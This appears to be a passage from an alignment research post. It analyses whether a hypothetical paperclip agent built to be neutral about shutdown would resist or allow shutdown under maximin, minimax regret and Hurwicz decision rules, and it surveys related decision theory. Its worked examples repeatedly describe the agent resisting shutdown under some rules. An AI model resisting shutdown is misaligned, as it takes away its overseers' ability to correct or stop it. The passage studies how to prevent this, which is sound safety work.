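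Axioms that don't refer to a benchmark leave the choice open. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) studies convex completions in general, with cautious expected utility as its main example, and allows any nonempty set of utilities. The three rankings in the table are all convex and respect unanimity on the bonus set, so we can't use convexity to choose between them.

An agent that could make hundreds of paperclips needs a wider range of bonuses to satisfy POST. Widening the range widens the agent's preference gaps, and once maximin fills those gaps, the agent will give up more paperclips to shift probability between lengths. With $d$ between −1,000 and 1,000 and the short benchmark, moving just 0.01 of Allow's probability from length 2 to length 1 is worth 9.98 paperclips to the agent.

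If $d$ can be any real number, each lottery with some chance of length 2 has a lowest score of $-\infty$ on the short benchmark. Allow, Hasten and Resist all tie, so an agent that breaks ties at random sometimes resists. An agent that could rule out length 2 completely would always do so, even if this meant making no paperclips. Cerreia-Vioglio et al. avoid infinite values by assuming that prizes lie between a fixed minimum and maximum and that all the functions rank them in the same order. Every certainty equivalent then falls within that range, but the functions in the bonus set don't all rank prizes in the same order.

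### Maximin on the length-by-length set

On the length-by-length set, Allow scores (1, 3) and Resist scores (0, 2). Allow's worst score is 1 and Resist's is 0, so the agent allows shutdown. The probabilities of the lengths don't affect this choice, so the agent would still allow shutdown if resisting raised the chance of length 2 from one in a million to nearly one.

These functions aren't expected utilities over trajectories, so Maccheroni's theorem doesn't cover them. The closest precedent is Wald's rule, with trajectory lengths in place of economic scenarios. If one option is better than another at every length, its worst score is higher too, so the agent never resists shutdown when resisting would leave it worse off at every length.

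The rule must apply only to same-length lotteries. Suppose the agent could make shutdown at length 1 impossible and make two paperclips by length 2 for certain. If the agent took the worst score over all the lengths still possible, this option would score 2 and beat Allow's 1. The agent would then give up a paperclip at length 2 to rule out early shutdown.

Even among same-length lotteries, maximin passes the cost test only weakly. If Resist has utilities (1, 2) and Allow has (1, 3), the two tie because each has a worst utility of 1, just as they tied on security in Levi's procedure. An agent that breaks ties at random will therefore sometimes resist.

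Ties like this are fairly common because an agent's total usually grows with time, so its worst score usually comes from the shortest length. Suppose there are 100 possible lengths, and one plan makes one paperclip per timestep, so its total rises from 1 at the shortest length to 100 at the longest. Another plan makes one paperclip in the first timestep and then spends everything on resisting shutdown, so its total stays at 1. Maximin ranks the plans equally because both have a worst total of 1, even though the second plan is worse at the other 99 lengths.

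### Two ways to break the ties

One repair is to remove dominated options before applying maximin. Denœux does this in the investment example, where the investor discards stock 5 because it never pays more than stock 1 and sometimes pays less. On the length-by-length set, (1, 3) dominates (1, 2), so the agent always allows shutdown. The agent never chooses a dominated lottery, so it passes the cost test.

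This repair doesn't fill every gap. Suppose a third plan scores (5, 1). It also has a worst score of 1, and it neither dominates nor is dominated by either of the other two. The agent therefore chooses at random between (5, 1) and (1, 2), and still does so after (1, 2) is improved to (1, 3), which by definition makes this a preference gap. The gap doesn't undermine shutdown neutrality, but users who want a definite answer won't always get one.

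Leximin does rank all three. It compares the worst scores first and, if they tie, the second-worst scores, and so on:

| Plan | Worst score | Second-worst score | Leximin rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Raising an option's score at one length, without lowering it at any other, always improves its leximin rank, because when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, at least one position improves and none gets worse. Leximin therefore passes the cost test in full. A leximin agent that leaves different-length trajectories unranked also passes the gap test.

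Leximin is hard to express as a single number for an optimiser to maximise, because it isn't continuous. It ranks (1, 100) above (1, 1), but (1.001, 1.001) above (1, 100). An improvement in the worst score, however small, outweighs a loss of nearly 99 at the other length. The same is true of removing dominated options and then applying maximin.

This makes both repaired rules much less useful than Thornley's sum. Like plain maximin, both pick Exploit over Invest. They would do so even if Invest earned the user \$3 million at length 2, which has a probability of 0.99, because only the dollar that Invest gives up at length 1 affects the choice.

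## Ranking options by their largest regret

Minimax regret ranks options by their largest regret. An option's regret on a given utility function is how far it falls short of the best available option. Unlike maximin, minimax regret doesn't count a low score against an option if every alternative scores just as low.

For a menu $M$ of available lotteries, the regret of $p$ under $u$ is

$$r_u(p)=\max_{q\in M}\mathrm{EU}_u(q)-\mathrm{EU}_u(p),$$

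and the agent picks the lottery with the lowest value of

$$R(p)=\max_{u\in U} r_u(p).$$

In the ice cream shop, the best available richness is 8 and the best available freshness is 7:

| Flavour | Richness regret | Freshness regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistachio | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mint | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Mint choc chip | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The customer picks mint choc chip. Replacing one function $u$ with $au+b$, where $a$ is positive, changes every regret under it from $r_u(p)$ to $a\,r_u(p)$, because $b$ cancels. The rule therefore needs comparable units but not comparable levels.

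Levi's requirement that the set include weighted averages makes no difference here. An option's regret under a weighted average of two functions is never more than the same weighted average of its two regrets, so adding averages can't raise its largest regret.

### Savage's rule and the axiom it gives up

Leonard Savage introduced the minimax regret rule in 1951 for choices in which nobody knows the probabilities of the states of the world. He suggested the rule but did not endorse it, as Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*.

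Denœux applies it to the investor who was choosing between stocks. With the dominated stock 5 already discarded, he adds a new stock 6:

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest regret without stock 6 | Largest regret with stock 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 71 | 75 |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | **26** | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 27 | **27** |
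| 6 | 0 | 100 | 0 | – | 49 |

Without stock 6, the investor buys stock 2. Maximin's choice, stock 1, comes last because its regret in the second scenario is 71. Adding stock 6 raises the best payoff in that scenario from 96 to 100, which adds 4 to stock 2's largest regret. Stock 4's largest regret comes from the first scenario and stays at 27. So the investor switches from stock 2 to stock 4 when stock 6 becomes available, even though they don't buy stock 6.

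The rule therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that adding an option never changes how the existing options compare. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), an early axiomatic study of rules for such choices, calls this axiom row adjunction. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) state it in terms of choices, so that a method may switch to a newly added option but not to any other. Savage's rule does satisfy the slides' "bonus invariance" axiom, which requires a rule to ignore a constant added to every payoff in one state.

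What does the rule keep in exchange? Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, extend Milnor's results and give maximin and minimax regret the following axioms in common:

- The ranking within each menu is complete and transitive.
- Relabelling the options or the states changes nothing.
- An option that is better in every state ranks higher.
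- An even mixture of two equally ranked options ranks at least as high as either.
- Rankings survive in the limit when payoffs change gradually.
- Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing.

Maximin is the only rule that adds full independence of irrelevant alternatives and a weak form of the Independence axiom, which says that mixing every option with the same fixed payoff doesn't change their ranking. Minimax regret is the only rule that adds a stronger form, in which the payoff mixed in may differ from state to state, and a weaker condition on menus. Under the weaker condition, a new option can change the ranking of the old ones only if it is the sole best option in some state. Stock 6 is the sole best option in scenario 2, so adding it can change the choice.

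Both results require payoffs in different states to overlap. Puppe and Schlag imagine a firm whose highest possible profit in a recession is below its lowest possible profit in a boom. The axioms then also permit rules that ignore one of the two states. If we treat trajectory lengths as the states, applying minimax regret requires only that units be comparable across lengths, but checking for overlap requires comparing payoff levels across them. The preferences of an agent that satisfies POST can't settle that comparison.

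Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives to identify ambiguity from behaviour. The same idea applies to utility sets. If the set has only one function, minimising regret means maximising that function, and unchosen options never affect the choice. So if an agent is known to minimise its largest regret, a switch like the investor's shows that its set has more than one function. Choices made by the cautious rule for money lotteries give an observer no such evidence.

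### Asking people about their utilities

Computer scientists adopted minimax regret for software that makes recommendations to people whose tastes are only roughly known. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, treat every utility function that fits the known bounds as possible. They acknowledge the problem with irrelevant alternatives and the common complaint that the rule is too cautious. But they value its guarantee that if an option's largest regret is 5, no other option can exceed its utility to the user by more than 5.

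Their method avoids comparing every pair of options:

1. Find the option with the smallest largest regret against a short list of rivals.
2. Search all the options and utility functions for the rival that would make the user regret this choice most.
3. If that regret is larger than step 1 allowed for, add the rival to the list and start again. Otherwise, stop.

This method took 15 seconds on a car rental problem with about 62 billion possible configurations, and it needed constraints from only 63 rivals. On a house-buying problem with about 48 million configurations, it took 0.48 seconds and needed constraints from seven rivals.

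When the smallest achievable regret is still too large, the software asks the user whether the utility of some combination of features is above a given value. It can pose this as a choice between that combination and a gamble. The most successful practical strategy was to ask about the least certain utilities that affected either the current recommendation or the option that could beat it by the most. Over 45 trials with simulated users, this strategy cut regret in the car rental problem from about 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% after 80 questions.

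Regan and Boutilier extended this to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and earns a reward for each action it takes. The agent knows how its actions change the state but knows only upper and lower bounds on the rewards. A policy's regret under a given reward function is how far it falls short of the best policy for that function. The agent chooses the policy that minimises the largest regret over all reward functions within the bounds.

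They tested this on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions each, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. Choosing questions by regret found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions on average. By then, the total width of the bounds was still 67.8% of its starting value, because most of the remaining uncertainty didn't affect the choice of policy. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, the regret-based method asked about 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% for a similar method based on maximin.

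Regret is harder to compute than the worst case. Programmers can often solve maximin problems one timestep at a time, but with regret, this would let the imagined adversary pick a different reward function at every step instead of one for the whole problem. Regan and Boutilier could compute exact answers only for small problems, though an approximation came within 10% of the exact answers on average.

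In both projects, the user has a utility function that the software has not been given. Asking the user questions helps because the answers rule out wrong candidates. The paperclip agent has no correct bonus for long trajectories, so no candidate can be ruled out as wrong. Narrowing its set of bonuses would change its preferences, and narrowing the set enough would make the agent violate POST.

### Training against a regret-seeking adversary

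More recent work uses regret to choose training situations. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the example of a mouse that is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. It might learn to go to the corner instead. That policy loses little reward on average in training, but it has high regret in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that looks for high-regret mazes will therefore keep presenting them until the mouse learns to find the cheese.

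Here the regret ranges over mazes, with a single true reward function, rather than over a utility set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about training that stops within some margin of the optimum:

- If the mazes that separate the two goals make up a share of training no larger than this margin, then ordinary training for the highest average reward can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal.
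- If training instead minimises the largest expected regret, the policy's average reward is within the same margin of the optimum for every possible mix of mazes.

Their experiments used three maze environments and varied the share of separating mazes from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Agents trained the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two environments and 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%. Agents trained with the most flexible adversary, which was given the true best reward for each maze, generalised correctly in all three environments at every nonzero share tested.

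That adversary had information that developers usually lack. When it had to estimate the best reward from past attempts, training with it worked less well than ordinary training in an environment where the mouse collects keys to open chests, because high rewards were rare there and the estimates were poor. An adversary also can't repeat a separating maze that never comes up, unless it can create one by editing other mazes.

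The second theorem doesn't apply to utility sets. The mouse can see which maze it is in, so one policy can be optimal in every maze and have no regret in any of them. The functions in a utility set rank different options highest, so usually every option has some regret under at least one function. Minimising the largest regret selects an option without removing this conflict.

When some regret is unavoidable, its size doesn't show how bad the result could be. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that comparing an AI with the best possible performance can't separate disappointing outcomes from harmful ones. They first compare it with a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doing nothing scores 0 on two utility functions, while a risky action scores 9 on one and −8 on the other.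 The largest regret is 9 for doing nothing and 8 for the risky action. Minimax regret therefore picks the risky action, which could leave people 8 worse off than the baseline, over doing nothing, which could only miss a gain.

### Regret on the bonus set

The shutdown calculations that follow are again new. With the same limit of nine paperclips and the same bonus $d$ between −10 and 10 as for maximin, Allow scores $1.2+0.1d$ and Resist scores $1.8+0.9d$. Because the scores change in a straight line with $d$, each option's largest regret is at one end of the range:

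| Option | Score at $d=-10$ | Score at $d=10$ | Regret at $d=-10$ | Regret at $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Resist | −7.2 | 10.8 | 7.4 | 0 |

Resist has a smaller largest regret (7.4) than the alternative (8.6), so the agent resists shutdown. Moving the bonus from long trajectories to short ones reversed maximin's choice, but it doesn't change the choice here.

Let $D(d)=0.6+0.8d$ be Resist's lead over Allow in expected utility. Allow's largest regret is $D(10)$ and Resist's is $-D(-10)$. The agent resists when Allow's largest regret is larger, which means $D(10)+D(-10)$ is positive. Since $D$ is a straight line, this sum equals $2D(0)$. The agent therefore chooses whichever option has the higher expected utility at $d=0$, the midpoint of the range, where the bonus is zero.

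The same holds for any two lotteries. When it has only two options, the agent behaves exactly like Thornley's original paperclip maximiser, so the rule would cancel the effect of the preference gaps its developers gave it. The agent fails the cost test by resisting shutdown. It also fails the gap test, because it always prefers a long trajectory with three paperclips to a short one with two.

Widening the range equally in both directions doesn't change any choice between two options. With $d$ between −1,000 and 1,000, the largest regrets are 800.6 for Allow and 799.4 for Resist, so the agent still resists. Moving only one end can change the choice. If $d$ runs from −12 to 10, Resist's largest regret rises to 9 while Allow's stays at 8.6, so the agent allows shutdown. Both ranges satisfy POST, so the agent's preferences between trajectories don't determine which one to use. The range from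 −12 to 10 has a midpoint of −1, which makes the agent act as though long trajectories were worth one paperclip less. In some other choices, it would give up paperclips for early shutdown. If $d$ can be any real number, both options have infinite regret and the rule can't choose between them.

### How an unchosen option changes the decision

Suppose the agent also has an option T, which leads to certain shutdown at length 1 with two paperclips. T scores 2 under every function, because short trajectories get no bonus. At $d=-10$, T raises the best available score from 0.2 to 2, which adds 1.8 to Resist's regret. The largest regrets are now 8.6 for Allow, 8.8 for T and 9.2 for Resist. Adding T therefore makes the agent switch from Resist to Allow, even though it doesn't choose T.

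Adding another option, L, can switch the ranking back. L leads to certain shutdown at length 2 with two paperclips, so it scores $2+d$. At $d=10$, L raises the best available score from 10.8 to 12, which adds 1.2 to the largest regrets of Allow and T.

| Option | Largest regret: Allow and Resist only | With T added | With T and L added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 8.6 | **8.6** | 9.8 |
| Resist | **7.4** | 9.2 | **9.2** |
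| T | – | 8.8 | 10 |
| L | – | – | 10 |

The agent never picks T or L from these menus, but whether it allows shutdown depends on which of them is available. A test that offered only Allow and Resist wouldn't predict what the agent did when it had a third option. Knowing which actions are physically possible wouldn't be enough either, because a planning system calculates regret from the options it has generated.

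Choosing Allow from the three options is also odd because the agent would reject Allow if the only alternative were T or Resist. In choices between two options, the agent goes by expected paperclips, which are 2 for T, 1.8 for Resist and 1.2 for Allow.

With T on the menu, Allow isn't best under any function in the set, because T beats it when $d$ is below 8 and Resist beats it when $d$ is above −0.75. Allow is therefore not V-admissible, and Levi's first stage would remove it. An agent that then compared the remaining two options by regret would choose T. Once L is available, Resist isn't best under any function either, because T or L always scores higher. In each of the larger menus, minimax regret picks a compromise that Levi's first stage would exclude.

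### Regret on the length-by-length set

On the length-by-length set, Allow scores (1, 3) and Resist scores (0, 2). Allow has no regret at either length and Resist has a regret of 1 at both, so the agent allows shutdown. As with maximin, the rule should apply only to same-length lotteries, which excludes comparisons with T or L.

Minimax regret also breaks the tie that maximin left. If Allow scores (1, 3) and Resist scores (1, 2), their largest regrets are 0 and 1, so the agent picks Allow. When one of two options dominates the other, the dominating option has zero regret at every length and the other has positive regret at one or more lengths, so the agent always picks the dominating option. This holds however developers scale the functions, because rescaling can't turn a positive regret into zero.

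Minimax regret gives the same ranking as Thornley's sum when there are only two options and two lengths. If one option is behind by 1 at the first length and ahead by 2 at the second, it has a lower maximum regret and a higher total than the other. This is why both rules pick Invest over Exploit.

In larger menus, a dominated option can tie for first place. Suppose that resisting makes the agent lose one paperclip only if the agent reaches the second timestep, and that the agent can also choose Rush, which makes five paperclips immediately and none later.

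| Option | Total at length 1 | Total at length 2 | Regret at length 1 | Regret at length 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Resist | 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Rush | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Allow dominates Resist, but both have a largest regret of 4 because neither makes as many paperclips as Rush at length 1. An agent that breaks ties at random will therefore sometimes resist and fail the cost test. The rule never ranks a dominated option above the option that dominates it, because the dominated option has at least as much regret at every length. If Resist makes fewer paperclips than Allow at every length, its largest regret is greater and the agent won't choose it.

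Removing dominated options before applying the rule solves this, as it did for maximin. The regrets of the remaining options don't change, because a dominated option is never the only one with the best score at any length. The agent then always allows shutdown in this example and passes the cost test in general.

Menu dependence can still make the agent less useful. Suppose the agent can also choose Borrow, which puts \$3 in the user's account at the first timestep and takes it out at the second, so it scores (3, 0). Invest could now fall short by \$3 at length 1, while Exploit falls short by at most \$2 at either length. The agent therefore switches from Invest to Exploit and gives up a better result at length 2, which it has a 0.99 chance of reaching. Thornley's sum ranks Invest above Exploit whatever other options are available.

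With three lengths, the agent's choices between pairs can run in a circle. Consider three plans with these totals:

| Plan | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Q | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| R | 2 | 3 | 10 |

Between P and Q, the largest regrets are 2 and 3 respectively, so the agent picks P. Between Q and R they are also 2 and 3, so it picks Q. Between R and P they are 1 and 4, so it picks R. These choices form a cycle. None of the plans dominates another, and the cycle doesn't make the agent fail the cost test, but it violates Acyclicity, one of the conditions from which Thornley derives POSL. Developers who used minimax regret with three or more lengths couldn't rely on that derivation and would have to train the agent directly to have preferences only between same-length lotteries.

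## Weighing the worst against the best utility

The Hurwicz rule scores an option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected utilities. For a utility set $U$ and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the score is

$$H_\alpha(p)=\alpha\min_{u\in U}\mathrm{EU}_u(p)+(1-\alpha)\max_{u\in U}\mathrm{EU}_u(p),$$

and the agent picks the option with the highest score. Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the worst case, which Denœux calls the "pessimism index". Some writers put $\alpha$ on the best case instead. With $\alpha=1$ the rule is maximin, and with $\alpha=0$ the agent looks only at the best case.

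In the ice cream shop, the scores are:

| Flavour | Worst score | Best score | Hurwicz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistachio | 2 | 8 | $8-6\alpha$ |
| Mint | 3 | 6 | $6-3\alpha$ |
| Mint choc chip | 4 | 7 | $7-3\alpha$ |

Mint choc chip scores one point more than mint whatever $\alpha$ is, so the rule keeps the customer's existing preference. Pistachio comes first if $\alpha$ is below 1/3, second if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and last if it is above 2/3. All three rankings complete the same incomplete preferences, and those preferences give no reason to choose one value of $\alpha$ over another.

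The investor's choice of stock also depends on $\alpha$. In Denœux's example, stock 4 scores 49 at $\alpha=0.5$ and stock 3 scores 48.5. Stock 3 scores highest if $\alpha$ is below about 0.49, and stock 1, the maximin choice, scores highest only if $\alpha$ is above 0.975. Stock 2, the minimax regret choice among the same four, never scores highest, because stock 4 has both a better worst payoff and a better best payoff.

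### Why only the extremes count

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission in February 1951. He meant it for choices where there is too little evidence to assign probabilities to the states of the world. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he was mainly interested in the wider class of rules that use only an option's worst and best cases. He and Kenneth Arrow later published a theorem about this class in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972).

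The 2020 post gives a simplified version with four axioms:

- **Structure:** weak preference is reflexive and transitive.
- **Weak dominance:** an option that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, and one that is better in every state ranks higher.
- **Permutation:** it doesn't matter which state yields which utility.
- **Merging:** if neither option distinguishes between two states, treating them as one state doesn't change how the options compare.

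Together, these make the agent indifferent between any two options with the same worst and best utilities. Take (1, 1.5, 5) and (1, 2, 5), where each number is the utility in one state. By weak dominance, the following options are in ascending order, though some may tie:

$$(1,1,5),\quad (1,1.5,5),\quad (1,2,5),\quad (1,5,5).$$

The first option ties with (5, 1, 1) by permutation. Both (5, 1, 1) and (1, 5, 5) have equal utilities in the last two states, so we can merge those states and compare (5, 1) with (1, 5), which tie by permutation. The first and last options in the list therefore tie, and so do all the options between them.

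The argument relies most on merging, and Denœux gives an example in its favour. If the investor ranks stocks by their average payoff across the three scenarios, stock 4 ranks first, with 41 to stock 2's 40.3. If the first scenario is then split in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, its payoffs count twice and stock 2 ranks first, with 42.5 to stock 4's 36.25. Whether there is life on Mars shouldn't affect the investment, and under the Hurwicz rule it doesn't, because splitting a scenario leaves the worst and best payoffs unchanged.

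In a later printing of their essay, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) emphasise that their criterion doesn't presuppose a fixed list of states. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, do without states altogether. Their agent knows only the set of possible consequences of each action. They assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which minimax regret violates. They also assume that if two actions share a possible consequence, and all the first action's other possible consequences are better than all the second's, the first action is at least as good. Under these assumptions, again, only the worst and best consequences can matter. The rules that satisfy their assumptions include the Hurwicz rule and a rule that compares worst cases first and uses best cases to break ties.

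### Completing preferences with a weight

The axioms for ignorance don't say how a complete ranking should relate to an incomplete one. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, derive the Hurwicz rule as a way to complete preferences. Like Gilboa and colleagues, they pair an objective ranking that may have gaps with a complete subjective ranking for forced choices. But they replace Caution, which favours a sure thing whenever the objective case for the alternative is incomplete, with a condition called security-potential dominance. It relies on two comparisons:

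- One act is more secure than another if it is objectively at least as good as every sure thing that the other is at least as good as.
- One act has more potential than another if every sure thing that fails to be objectively at least as good as the other also fails to be at least as good as it.

If an act is at least as secure as another and has at least as much potential, the agent must subjectively find it at least as good. This means that the act's worst and best expected utilities across the agent's set of beliefs are both at least as high as the other's.

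In Ellsberg's urn, the bet on "red or yellow" has expected winnings between \$33.33 and \$100, and the bet on black between \$0 and \$66.67, so the condition ranks "red or yellow" higher. Unanimity doesn't, because if all 60 uncertain balls are black, the bet on black is worth twice as much. The new condition doesn't rank "red or yellow" against a certain \$40, because the \$40 is more secure and the bet has more potential. A Hurwicz agent takes the bet if $\alpha$ is below 0.9.

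Frick and colleagues prove that, given fairly standard axioms for each ranking, the subjective ranking must follow the Hurwicz rule, with the same beliefs and utility function as the objective one. If the objective ranking has gaps, exactly one value of $\alpha$ fits the pair of rankings. That value comes from the forced choices, so two agents with identical gaps can have different values of $\alpha$.

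Frick and colleagues report that Grant, Rich and Stecher used an equivalent condition, with weaker assumptions about the subjective ranking, to derive a more general rule. Under this rule, forced choices still depend on the worst and best expected utilities, but the agent needn't combine them with a fixed weight.

Forced choices alone don't reveal $\alpha$ either. In an example from Frick and colleagues, one agent has $\alpha=0.75$ and considers probabilities between 1/6 and 5/6 for the first of three states. Another has $\alpha=1$ and considers probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3. Both treat the other two states as equally likely. The first agent's wider range exactly offsets its milder pessimism, so the two make all the same choices. Their choices can differ once they learn that the third state is impossible and update each of their probabilities. A bet that pays one unit of utility in the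 first state was worth 1/3 to both, but is now worth about 0.44 to the first agent and 0.5 to the second.

Bardier and colleagues allow different sets of beliefs for the worst and best cases. They start from a ranking that may be incomplete, which places one act at least as high as another when its worst case over one set and its best case over the other are both at least as good. Any completion that meets the standard axioms ranks acts by a weighted average of their worst and best cases, and the weight is again unique if the original ranking was incomplete.

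Their example is a basketball fan whose team, according to experts, has between a 1/3 and a 1/2 chance of winning. The fan can bet \$30 on the team to win \$50, or \$30 against it to win \$34. With the experts' figures, betting against the team is better in both the worst case and the best case. But suppose the fan adds 0.02 to the team's chances when working out the best case. Betting on the team then has a slightly better best case (5.8 against 5.69, in units of utility) but still a worse worst case (−1.67 against 1), so the fan has no preference between the bets. Under a completion, the fan would back the team only if $\alpha$ were below about 0.04.

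Like the theorem behind maximin, these derivations assume that the agent can rank any two sure outcomes, so they don't cover an agent that satisfies POST. I think developers would also have to choose $\alpha$ themselves. Frick and colleagues infer it from the ranking that an agent expresses when it has to choose, but a POST agent that has to choose between a short trajectory and a long one picks at random. It therefore has no degree of pessimism for developers to discover.

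### One fixed bonus

The shutdown calculations from here on are new and don't come from the papers on the Hurwicz rule. Take the bonus set with $d$ between −10 and 10, added to trajectories of length 2, and let $m(X)$ and $P_2(X)$ again be a lottery's expected paperclips and its probability of length 2. Its expected utility is $m(X)+P_2(X)\,d$, which is lowest at $d=-10$ and highest at $d=10$, so

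$$H_\alpha(X)=\alpha\big(m(X)-10P_2(X)\big)+(1-\alpha)\big(m(X)+10P_2(X)\big)=m(X)+10(1-2\alpha)\,P_2(X).$$

This is the expected utility of $X$ under the member of the set with a bonus of $10(1-2\alpha)$, so the Hurwicz agent behaves exactly like an expected utility maximiser with that bonus.

| $\alpha$ | Fixed bonus for length 2 | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.2 | **10.8** |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | **1.8** |
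| 0.5375 | −0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.6 | −2 | **1** | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | **0.2** | −7.2 |

The agent picks Allow over Resist only if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5375. At $\alpha=0.5$, the agent maximises expected paperclips, as it did under minimax regret with two options. Unlike under minimax regret, it still does so when more options are added, because each option's score depends on that option alone.

Choosing a high enough $\alpha$ doesn't make the agent neutral. It will give up paperclips to shift probability toward length 2 if the long trajectory's paperclips plus the bonus exceed the short trajectory's paperclips, and toward length 1 if they fall short. It gains nothing from shifting probability only when the two totals happen to be equal.

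With the totals for Allow, short and long trajectories are worth the same at $\alpha=0.6$, since a short one is worth 1 and a long one is worth $3-2=1$. If the long trajectory made six paperclips instead of three, it would be worth 4, and the agent would give up as many as $0.8\cdot 3=2.4$ paperclips to move 0.8 of the probability from the short trajectory to the long one. If the long trajectory made only one paperclip, it would be worth −1, and the agent would give up paperclips to make early shutdown more likely. Developers could retune $\alpha$ for each situation, but they would need to know in advance how many paperclips each length would yield, and the agent's own actions affect those numbers.

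The threshold also depends on where we attach the bonus. Moving it to length 1 reversed maximin's choice. Here, the move gives short trajectories a fixed bonus of $10(1-2\alpha)$, and the agent picks Allow only if $\alpha$ is below 0.4625. No value of $\alpha$ makes the agent allow shutdown under both versions.

Widening the range of bonuses strengthens any preference the agent has for earlier or later shutdown. With $d$ between −1,000 and 1,000, a weight of 0.6 on the worst case gives a fixed bonus of −200 instead of −2, so the agent would sacrifice almost everything for early shutdown. If $d$ can be any real number, the worst score is negative infinity and the best is positive infinity, so their weighted average is undefined.

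Separate sets for the worst and best cases, as in Bardier and colleagues' model, don't help. If the lowest bonus in the first set is $l$ and the highest in the second is $h$, the agent still maximises expected utility with a bonus of $\alpha l+(1-\alpha)h$.

### Lengths between the worst and the best

On the length-by-length set, the agent takes a weighted average of its expected utilities at the worst and best lengths, with weight $\alpha$ on the worst. Allow has expected utilities of 1 and 3, so it scores $3-2\alpha$. Resist has 0 and 2, so it scores $2-2\alpha$. Allow scores one point higher for every $\alpha$, and the probabilities of the lengths don't affect either score.

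When only two lengths are possible and $\alpha$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the rule fully passes the cost test. It gives both utilities positive weight, so it separates (1, 3) from (1, 2), which tied under maximin. As with the earlier rules, this holds only if the agent applies the rule to same-length lotteries and leaves other pairs unranked.

With three lengths, the agent ignores the one with the middle utility. Suppose allowing shutdown gives (1, 2, 5) paperclips and resisting gives (1, 1.5, 5). Both score $5-4\alpha$, so an agent that breaks ties at random sometimes resists and gives up half a paperclip given length 2. With 100 possible lengths, the agent could ignore 98. A plan whose total rises steadily from 1 to 100 ties with one that stays at 1 until the last length, when it jumps to 100.

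Ignoring the intermediate utilities follows from the axioms for ignorance, but an agent comparing lotteries length by length isn't ignorant in the sense those axioms assume. It knows that the 1.5 and the 2 belong to the same length, so it can see that resisting brings only losses. Ben Larbi and colleagues point out that an agent can't make this kind of comparison if it knows only the set of consequences.

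One repair is to give some weight to every utility, not just the worst and best. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) sorts an option's utilities from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average, with a separate weight for each position. With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, allowing shutdown scores $0.5+0.2+2=2.7$ and resisting scores $0.5+0.15+2=2.65$. As long as every weight is positive, raising the utility at one length without lowering any other always raises the score, so the agent passes the cost test. Removing dominated options before applying the original rule would also work, but it can leave gaps, as it did with maximin.

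Developers would have to choose all these weights. Denœux describes a method, due to Ronald Yager, that needs only one parameter, the degree of optimism, and picks the most evenly spread weights that match it. For three positions and an optimism of 0.2, the weights from worst to best are about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08.

Positive weights don't stop irrelevant lengths from affecting the choice. Ben Larbi and colleagues note that under the Hurwicz rule, adding the same consequence to two actions can change which one is better. With $\alpha=0.6$, Exploit (1, 1) scores 1 and Invest (0, 3) scores 1.2. Adding a third length at which both leave the user with \$4 raises Exploit to 2.2 and Invest to 1.6, so the agent switches to Exploit even though its choice makes no difference at that length. The repaired rule with weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 also picks Exploit from the longer lists, by 2.2 to 1.9. Thornley's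 sum ranks the options as before, because both gain the same amount.

However, the sum has its own problem with merging. Suppose developers divide the first timestep into three shorter ones, each with the same totals as the original. Exploit then has (1, 1, 1, 1) and Invest has (0, 0, 0, 3). The unweighted sum now favours Exploit by 4 to 3, although only the division of time has changed. The original Hurwicz rule would score both options as before.

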